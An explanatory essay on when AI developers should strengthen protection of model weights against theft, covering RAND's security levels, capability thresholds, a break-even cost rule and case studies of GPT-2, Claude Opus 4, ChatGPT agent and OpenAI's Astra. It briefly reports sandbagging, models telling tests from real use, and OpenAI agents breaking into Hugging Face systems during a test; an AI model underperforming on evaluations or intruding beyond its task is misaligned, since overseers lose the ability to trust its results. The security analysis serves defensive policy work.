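# When AI developers should raise security before they know a model's capabilities require it

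## Why security has to be decided before the danger is known

Companies that build advanced AI models limit what users can get a model to do and guard the model itself against theft. Many have said they will strengthen both protections as their models become more dangerous, for instance once a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Such a promise needs a trigger, a stated condition for moving to stricter security. The trigger for theft protection is hard to choose because strong security takes a long time to build, tests for dangerous abilities often give no clear answer, and a developer cannot get a stolen model back.

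### What a thief gets

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model produces useful text. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited training costs of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. To run the model, they need only computing power and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, and RAND thought it might be possible to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

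*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, compares stolen weights with stolen research ideas. An idea is useful only to a thief who has the computers, data and engineers to exploit it. Stolen weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability" and can also be retrained for other purposes.

The trade publication SecurityWeek noted in its coverage of RAND's work that a skilled intruder can copy a model's weights and leave the original file unaltered, so the developer may never find out. Even a developer that discovered the theft could do little about it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with weights that developers publish on purpose. Hosting sites can delete the file, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it,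 alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot force a fix onto those copies. The problem is worse with stolen weights, because a thief can strip the safeguards from a leading model and has no reputation or business to protect.

It is uncertain how often this has happened. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press accounts about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring at best, because a competent thief leaves little evidence.

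### Why guarding weights differs from restricting users

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a September 2023 essay from METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives an example that separates the two kinds of protection. If a model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps for making a bioweapon, its developer would have to make sure that no user could get this help, by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and restricting access. It would also have to make sure that nobody could steal the weights and so get around those measures. If the developer could not keep users from getting this help, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. It would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop building further models with that ability if it could not prevent theft.

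METR held that safeguards on users must be ready before a developer deploys a model, whereas security must be ready before the developer can safely build it. Some failures of safeguards on users are also tolerable, because the developer can repair them. When someone finds a prompt that gets past a refusal, the developer can change the system for every user at once, but it has no comparable way to repair the theft of a weight file.

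A developer can test a finished model only after training it, and by then the weights exist and can be stolen. If the developer waits for tests to show a dangerous ability before raising security, the weights will have had too little protection in the meantime. The developer therefore has to base its security decision on earlier models, partial results from training, or a forecast.

### RAND's five levels of security

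Most discussion of how much security a developer needs uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, which it called attack vectors, in nine categories. Some are everyday crimes, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or tricking an employee out of a password. Others are espionage methods, such as bribery, extortion, training an agent to get hired by the company, or an armed break-in. Several are surprisingly cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong defenses in one category do not make up for weak ones in another, because even perfect software will not stop a bribed engineer from stealing the weights.

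RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and asked its experts how feasible each attack was for each class. The experts judged eight of the 38 attacks to be beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but within reach of states. From these judgments RAND built a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in which each level includes everything in the levels below it. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level at which attackers can realistically mount the attack it blocks. The attacker figures in the table are RAND's upper limits, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

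| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources behind one operation | One protection it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Encrypted weights and a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | No direct read access for staff; several people approve any full copy |
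| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use |

The SL4 cap relies on the size of weight files, which reached a terabyte or more for some leading models by 2024. RAND suggested limiting all data that leaves the protected system in a year to, say, 5% of the size of the weights. An intruder with full control of the system would then need 20 years to remove the whole file. But a compressed copy or part of the model may be enough for a thief, so RAND advised developers to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is when they set such limits. If a tenth of the data is enough, the intruder would need only two years, so the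 cap has to be tighter.

Each higher security level is much harder to reach. RAND expected SL3 to require a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and SL4 to require a team of about 100 with a veto over product decisions. No one could reach SL5 in 2024, and some of its measures could take years to put in place. According to Bengio and colleagues, by the end of 2025 some developers had committed to withstanding cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others had made no public commitment on security.

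The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore best read as informed estimates, and RAND offered them as a starting point rather than a standard. RAND also did not specify which models need which level. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds to decide that.

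### Thresholds, and the tests that are meant to detect them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will need stronger protection. Under the approach METR set out in 2023, a developer names the abilities that would be too dangerous for its current protections, states which protections would be enough, tests its models regularly for early signs of those abilities, and commits to pausing if the abilities appear before those protections are in place. Bengio and colleagues call such promises "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological or chemical weapons, then the developer adds security, controls on use and monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated documents with such commitments in 2025. They differ in how they define the thresholds, how often they test, and whether they start to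 act before a model reaches one.

The tests, known as evaluations, include fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks, and red-teaming, in which specialists spend days or weeks trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. A model can cross a threshold without either kind of test revealing it, and Bengio and colleagues give quite different kinds of reasons why.

Tests can miss a dangerous capability. The most direct way to test whether a model can help build a weapon is to have it help build one, which is itself dangerous, so testers tend towards safer substitutes that may miss the ability in question. In experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging, and models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. A red team with little time or restricted access may also find nothing even when the danger is there.

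A model that tests below a threshold can also cross it later. Much recent progress has come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as further training for particular tasks or more computing power for each answer. This matters especially for theft, because a thief can apply the same techniques to a stolen copy without the developer seeing. The relevant ability is what a determined thief could get the model to do over the following years, and a test before release measures only part of that.

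Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is, for example when it uses shortcuts to pick the right answers in a multiple-choice test. METR worried from the start about both tests that miss warning signs and tests that constantly raise false alarms.

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer that has to decide under these conditions can make two opposite mistakes.

| | The developer escalates | The developer does not escalate |
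|---|---|---|
| **The model is dangerous** | Protection is in place when it matters | Under-reaction: a thief may take a dangerous model for good |
| **The model is not dangerous** | Over-reaction: money and research time go to protection that the hazard did not require | No unnecessary cost |

Bengio and colleagues argue that governments face the same problem, which they call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

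Excessive security is easier to correct than inadequate security. A developer can relax measures that prove unnecessary, though it will not recover what it has spent on them, but it cannot undo the theft of a model once the file has been copied. Over-reaction still does harm, because strict security slows research, and a developer that delays its products may lose customers to a less careful rival. METR raised the possibility that caution could even increase the overall risk if cautious developers slow down while incautious ones press ahead. A developer that under-reacts may also avoid disaster by luck, if nobody tries to steal the model.

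### The break-even rule

Ordinary expected-cost reasoning gives a way to weigh the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let *L* be the average loss if it is dangerous and stays unprotected, allowing for the chance that nobody steals it. Let *C* be the cost of acting early, and *r* the share of the loss that the new security would prevent. Doing nothing then costs *p* × *L* on average. Escalating costs *C* whatever happens, plus the part of the loss that gets through, *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Escalating is the cheaper course when

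*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

In an example with invented numbers, raising security early costs $50 million, a dangerous model would cause a loss of $2,000 million, and the measure prevents half of that loss. The break-even probability of danger is 50 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 5%. At a probability of 10%, doing nothing costs $200 million on average and escalating costs $150 million, so it makes sense to escalate even though the model has a 90% chance of being harmless. At 2%, doing nothing costs $40 million and escalating costs $70 million, so the developer should hold off.

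The break-even probability depends heavily on the inputs. It rises to 25% if the measure prevents only a tenth of the loss, and falls to 0.5% if the loss is instead ten times larger. A high potential loss is not enough by itself to justify a measure, because security that the likely attacker can bypass has a small *r* and may never repay its cost.

The formula also treats the decision as a single choice, so it leaves out the value of waiting when a better test is due next month. It assumes, too, that a security measure works as soon as the developer decides on it. If the measure has a long lead time (the time from deciding on it to having it work), *p* has to describe the models the developer will have by then, which nobody has tested.

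Of the four quantities, *C* is the easiest to estimate. A developer knows what guards, engineers and hardware cost, although RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much productivity strict security would sacrifice. The estimate of *p* depends on the tests, so flaws in the tests make it less reliable. Estimates of *r* rely on expert judgement, and the experts disagree at SL4 and SL5. *L* is the hardest to estimate. Without confirmed thefts, there is no record from which to calculate how often thefts occur or how much harm they do. The loss also depends on what a thief could get from openly published models. Bengio and colleagues put the best of these less than a year behind the best closed ones, so stealing a model may give only a limited head start, though a year with a dangerous ability could be long enough to do serious harm. If an estimate of *L* is wrong by a factor of 100, the break-even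 probability is wrong by the same factor.

Unsurprisingly, the companies' safety documents typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation or nuclear power. But any developer that picks a trigger for raising security has taken a position on the quantities involved, even if it hasn't written the numbers down.

### Five answers

There are five main positions on what should trigger higher security. The most restrained is to wait until tests have shown the dangerous ability, which avoids putting harmless models under heavy security. The second, the cannot-rule-out rule, shifts the burden of proof, so that a developer raises security when it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. A third is to estimate when a dangerous model might plausibly exist and start building the security early enough to have it ready by then. A fourth is to fix the security level in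 advance for a whole kind of system, much as laboratories use biosafety levels, four standard sets of containment practices matched to the organism and the work. The last is to have no fixed trigger and require the developer to argue each case on its merits as the evidence comes in.

They disagree about whether tests can give warning in time, how much a developer can speed up security work after a warning, and how much harm over-reaction does. They also disagree about whether a company under commercial pressure can be trusted to judge its own case honestly when no rule binds it beforehand.

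## Wait until the capability has been shown

The most restrained position is that a developer should adopt stricter security only after tests, or events outside the laboratory, have shown that a model has a dangerous ability. Its best-known defenders write mainly about legislation and limits on releasing models, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to model theft.

The current version of this view took shape in 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) asked that the evidence behind any "highly committal policy" meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers do not clearly understand the risks it addresses. They also thought that much riskier models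 were likely to arrive soon. They therefore wanted an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests for dangerous abilities with monitoring of misuse after release, and a blueprint that set out in advance how to respond to possible findings. A developer that followed this advice would plan its security upgrade now and begin it when a test found a dangerous ability.

Under this position, test results count as evidence, so it is much easier to defend than waiting until people have been harmed. If a test showed a model guiding novices through the hard steps of making a pathogen, the developer would have its evidence before anyone was hurt.

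### Marginal risk

People who hold this view want to know a model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what is already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for estimating marginal risk when developers publish a model's weights. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 2% chance of success using the internet and free models, and a 3% chance using a stolen model. The stolen model's marginal risk is one percentage point, and only the harm from that extra point belongs in the loss that a developer enters in the break-even rule.

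By this reasoning, developers should concentrate their security against theft on the leading models, because a thief gains almost nothing from a model that is no better than one anybody can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly recommends reserving the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that surpass the best closed models.

Marginal risk is hard to measure, however. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research could not establish it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They attributed some of the disagreement among experts to studies that examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools. A developer that waits for such a comparison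 may have to do it itself.

### How early security can backfire

Security slows research. At RAND's SL3, for example, staff lose direct read access to the weights, which hinders research on a model's internal workings. Security can also shut out independent researchers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that when only a few companies can build leading models, only those companies' employees have the deep access that safety research needs. A developer could let outsiders work inside its secure environment, but each visitor adds another possible way for the weights to be stolen. Strict security can therefore reduce the evidence that should guide later decisions.

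The threat may also turn out not to exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero but further research could settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements resolved the question. They consider AI takeover the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and they distrust numerical estimates of AI risk in general. Insurers can price car insurance using records of past accidents, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a developer cannot put a meaningful probability into the break-even rule.

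The asteroid comparison is weaker for theft. Astronomers had seven years to keep measuring, and the asteroid could not arrive early, but a thief can take a model before the next round of tests. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, denies that anyone can separate out a class of speculative risks and give it low priority. It also rejects the idea that society should prepare only for immediate risks.

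Another argument for waiting is that repeated false alarms make people ignore later warnings. This is plausible, but it has the least evidence of the arguments for waiting. Its supporters can point out that OpenAI was mocked in 2019 for its warning about the language model GPT-2, though some other developers took the warning seriously enough to copy OpenAI's caution.

Finally, a precaution taken before anyone understands the threat may protect the wrong thing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. For biological weapons, they would put the main defences at later stages of an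 attack, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Those defences work whether the attacker used a stolen model, a free one or a textbook. They also think freely available models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so withholding a capability delays its spread only briefly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply less strongly to a company protecting its own files than to a government ban. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. A company that improves its own security before a danger has appeared does only the first of these. Narayanan and Kapoor also list the theft of a company's weights among the shocks that society should prepare for. They object to relying on secrecy as the main defence,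 and a developer can agree with them and still secure its weights.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The usual example of premature caution is OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced the model on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening passage, and on familiar subjects about half of its attempts were reasonable.

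OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", including for fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. These were forecasts, since nobody had yet used the model in these ways. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

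The full release took nine months. In May OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones privately with partners in AI and security. A third size followed in August and the full model in November. In deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others might replicate it, whether anyone was misusing the versions already out, and how much demand there was for good uses. It argued from marginal risk, judging that many groups could already train an equally capable model.

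OpenAI released the last version with a report on what it had learned. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat and that determined groups could build such a model without its help. The finding is also weak evidence about the full model, because the public did not have that model while OpenAI was gathering its evidence.

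Many researchers had objected from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The original fear looks weaker in hindsight. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20, and that much larger ones were freely available.

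Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, drew lessons from the episode that favour the evidence-first view. In a passage that Willison quotes, Clark observed that a person can be right about where a technology is heading and still have little chance of getting the timing right. In another passage, reproduced in the LessWrong post *GPT2 five years on*, he recommends a few policies that would be good in any future over a confident bet on one model of the risk. Clark also called policy "a ratchet", because governments rarely give back powers they have gained. If he is right, excessive caution is harder to undo than it looks, at least when it is written into law.

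OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages has defenders too. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, argued that fake media was easier to make than ever, that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth, and that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered misuse before release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long Stanford report, describes the staged release as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. It also recommends that independent auditors examine models during a staged release, and suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI had presented the decision as an experiment in publication norms that the field would eventually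 need. Some others followed its example. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of GROVER, a similar model, and that the AI company Hugging Face chose not to release the large GPT-2 model.

In hindsight OpenAI was more cautious than the hazard required, but the mistake did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for a model, and OpenAI lost some goodwill. The episode is less useful as a guide to protecting models from theft, because OpenAI was deciding what to publish, and GPT-2 provides no evidence of what happens when someone steals a model that could help make a pathogen. The harm from fake text also builds gradually, which leaves time to respond.

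A staged release also depends on security. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, at first offered the model only on hosted servers in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Once the weights leak, a developer can no longer watch for misuse before deciding on further access.

### The case against demanding proof

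*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the most direct reply to this position. It accepts that policy needs evidence, but argues that a very high standard of proof causes governments to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is not a representative sample of the dangers.

Part of the problem is that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also learn most about harms that are easy to measure in a laboratory. And a technology can have a good record until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues count those successes among the reasons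 engineers neglected safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that the 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues did not list the ties that five of its seventeen authors had to for-profit companies. Those ties are a reason to examine the article's argument more closely, but they do not refute it.

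They think early research on the ozone layer is a better example to follow. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. A developer that takes a forecast seriously may likewise pay for tests it would otherwise not have run.

How far this supports early security depends on the distinction Casper and colleagues draw between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or document their security. They concede that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, since these usually cost little and produce the missing evidence. Protection against theft doesn't fit neatly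 into either category. It concerns how a developer works, but SL4 requires far more than paperwork. Their argument strongly supports cheap measures such as logging who opens the weights and testing models more often, but it does not establish that a developer should pay for SL4 based on a forecast.

The case against waiting is stronger for theft than for most regulation, because a regulator that waits too long to restrict a product can still take it off the market, while a developer can't undo the theft of a model.

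### What has to be true for waiting to work

The evidence-first view is sound if tests reveal a dangerous ability in time and the developer can then raise its security quickly. The speed of the security work matters even if the tests are perfect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer finishes training a model in January, tests show a dangerous ability in March, and freely available models gain the same ability in November. A thief would gain most from stealing the model during the ten months between January and November. If the developer can install the necessary security in one month, the model is exposed for three of those ten months. If the work takes a year, the security is ready the following March, four months after the ability became freely available, so the developer pays for the security but leaves the model exposed for all ten months.

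A short lead over free models therefore supports waiting only if security can improve faster than competitors do. Otherwise the developer would have to isolate the model until the protection was ready, delaying its research and products as it had hoped to avoid doing.

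## Escalate when danger can no longer be ruled out

Under the cannot-rule-out rule, a developer treats a model as dangerous until someone makes a good case that it is below the capability threshold. This reverses the burden of proof that applies when a developer waits for demonstrated danger and treats the model as harmless until then.

The two approaches differ only when test results are mixed, which is common near a threshold. Both require more security if a model succeeds at every step where a weapon-maker would need help, and neither does if it fails at all of them.

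The rule also gives developers less reason to test poorly. A developer that waits for proof of danger saves money by testing lightly, because weak tests seldom find anything. Under this rule, a developer whose tests are too weak to rule out danger has to pay for the extra security. But the developer still judges whether its own evidence rules out danger, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it does.

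### The affirmative case

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adopted a version of this rule in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) revised a September 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The revision replaced tests specified in advance with an argument that staff must make for each model, which Anthropic called an affirmative case.

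The LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the procedure, in which staff test a model and then write a Capability Report that sets out the findings and argues that the threshold is "sufficiently far away". The report goes to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. The model stays under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the company's baseline safeguards, if Anthropic concludes that it is far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic cannot conclude this, the model needs the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) credits safety cases as the inspiration, which are structured arguments, common in industries such as nuclear power, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

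The words "sufficiently far" create a safety buffer below the threshold. The developer treats a model within that buffer as if it had reached the threshold, because the model may improve after testing.

An argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, such as an expert's impression that a model behaves unlike its predecessors. But the policy did not define "sufficiently far" numerically, so an outsider cannot easily check whether Anthropic applied the rule correctly.

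### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4. A model would reach the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's doubts began with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model was far enough below the threshold that ASL-2 protections were still adequate, but it did somewhat better on proxy tasks for biological weapons work. Anthropic expected a model to approach the threshold soon, so it decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had determined that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became mandatory, and time to find their faults.

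Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several of these substitute tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. None of this showed that a novice could build a weapon with its help. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 and that determining this takes longer as models approach a threshold.

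Anthropic added both kinds of protection. To limit misuse, it added classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material. At first, they blocked only material about biological weapons. To prevent theft, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, so an intruder who took over one employee's account would still lack the second approval. Access expires after a limited time. Company computers also run only approved programs, and some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews.

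The most unusual control limits outbound bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Like RAND's SL4 cap, it works because the weights are a large file. Suppose, for illustration, that they fill one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy them out in about 13 minutes, perhaps before anyone reads an alert. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes a little over nine days, during which the security team can find the abnormal traffic and cut it off. An intruder who sends the data more slowly to avoid notice needs even longer. But a copy compressed to a tenth of the size would get out in about 22 hours.

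RAND's yearly cap is stricter because it slows a thief even if nobody notices the break-in, whereas Anthropic's control depends on detecting the theft in time. Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected to lower the limits until an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits had already required Anthropic to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect other intrusions.

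ASL-3 aims to stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state-backed groups that attack many targets at once. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic in particular, along with about ten other groups that have state-level resources. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which include any employee who has or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic narrowed this part of the standard in the same month. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand insiders, so ASL-3 is weaker in that respect.

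Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for a state that already has weapons scientists, but less reassuring if the state's copy later leaks to people who have none.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard as part of the Opus 4 launch. Some controls may have been working earlier, but the rule as applied here did not guarantee ASL-3 protection for the weights from the moment they existed. Anthropic also said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

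### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

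ChatGPT agent could research a question across many web pages, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the system met the High threshold in biology but would treat it as High as a precaution. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was the first OpenAI launch treated as High in biology.

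OpenAI argued that recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together carry a model over the High threshold. Its earlier models had already been on the verge of High, and the new system was a little better. A developer that compares each model only with the one before could miss the cumulative gain, because no single comparison would show a jump.

The evidence was mixed. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. On tasks where searching helped little, it performed at about o3's level. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had not been trained to refuse requests. They found its knowledge close to a specialist's, but they also found errors that could set back a partly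 experienced person by months. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory instructions, the agent scored below the median expert.

OpenAI also tried to measure directly how much the agent helped novices. Contractors trained in sciences other than biology answered written questions about producing anthrax and the plant toxin abrin, once with ordinary internet resources and once with the agent as well. With the agent, their average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but a smaller effect is still possible. The contractors also used a pre-release version of the product rather than the version without refusals, so the result is better evidence of what a customer could get from the agent than of what a thief could get from stolen weights.

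Most of the new safeguards were meant to prevent misuse by customers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse weapons requests, ran two layers of automated monitoring on all of the agent's traffic and banned users who tried to obtain dangerous material. It also listed measures to protect the weights, including access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring for theft. It gave much less detail than Anthropic had and did not specify which attackers these measures should stop.

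Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who thought that, despite the uncertainty, releasing the system without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence as an example for other developers in its assessment *Risky Business*.

### Astra, August 2026

In the third case, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development and later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

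OpenAI published little of its evidence that day. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited several days of internal tests and expert judgement, and said the company had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

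OpenAI had already slowed some work before the announcement because its agents had recently broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and a further post on 1 September make it possible to separate most of the announcement's effects from those of the break-in. In the table, reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

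| What OpenAI did | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in | Resumed after two weeks, on a smaller scale and under stricter controls |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both the break-in and the doubt about Astra | Restarted on 28 August |
| Stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | The doubt about Astra | Many tasks were still on hold on 18 August |
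| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | The doubt about Astra | Continued after release |

The new requirements included isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, as well as encryption and stricter access controls for saved copies of the model. The monitoring system alerted staff when it detected a likely breach of an important security boundary. Staff were expected to stop the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

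The doubt lasted 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release two days later, describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

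OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had broken out of a browser's sandbox, though the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. OpenAI asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

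Even this evidence did not settle whether Astra had reached Critical. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened" systems, and a sceptic could say that one browser and one operating system are not many. A developer that insisted on conclusive proof might still have been debating the question in September.

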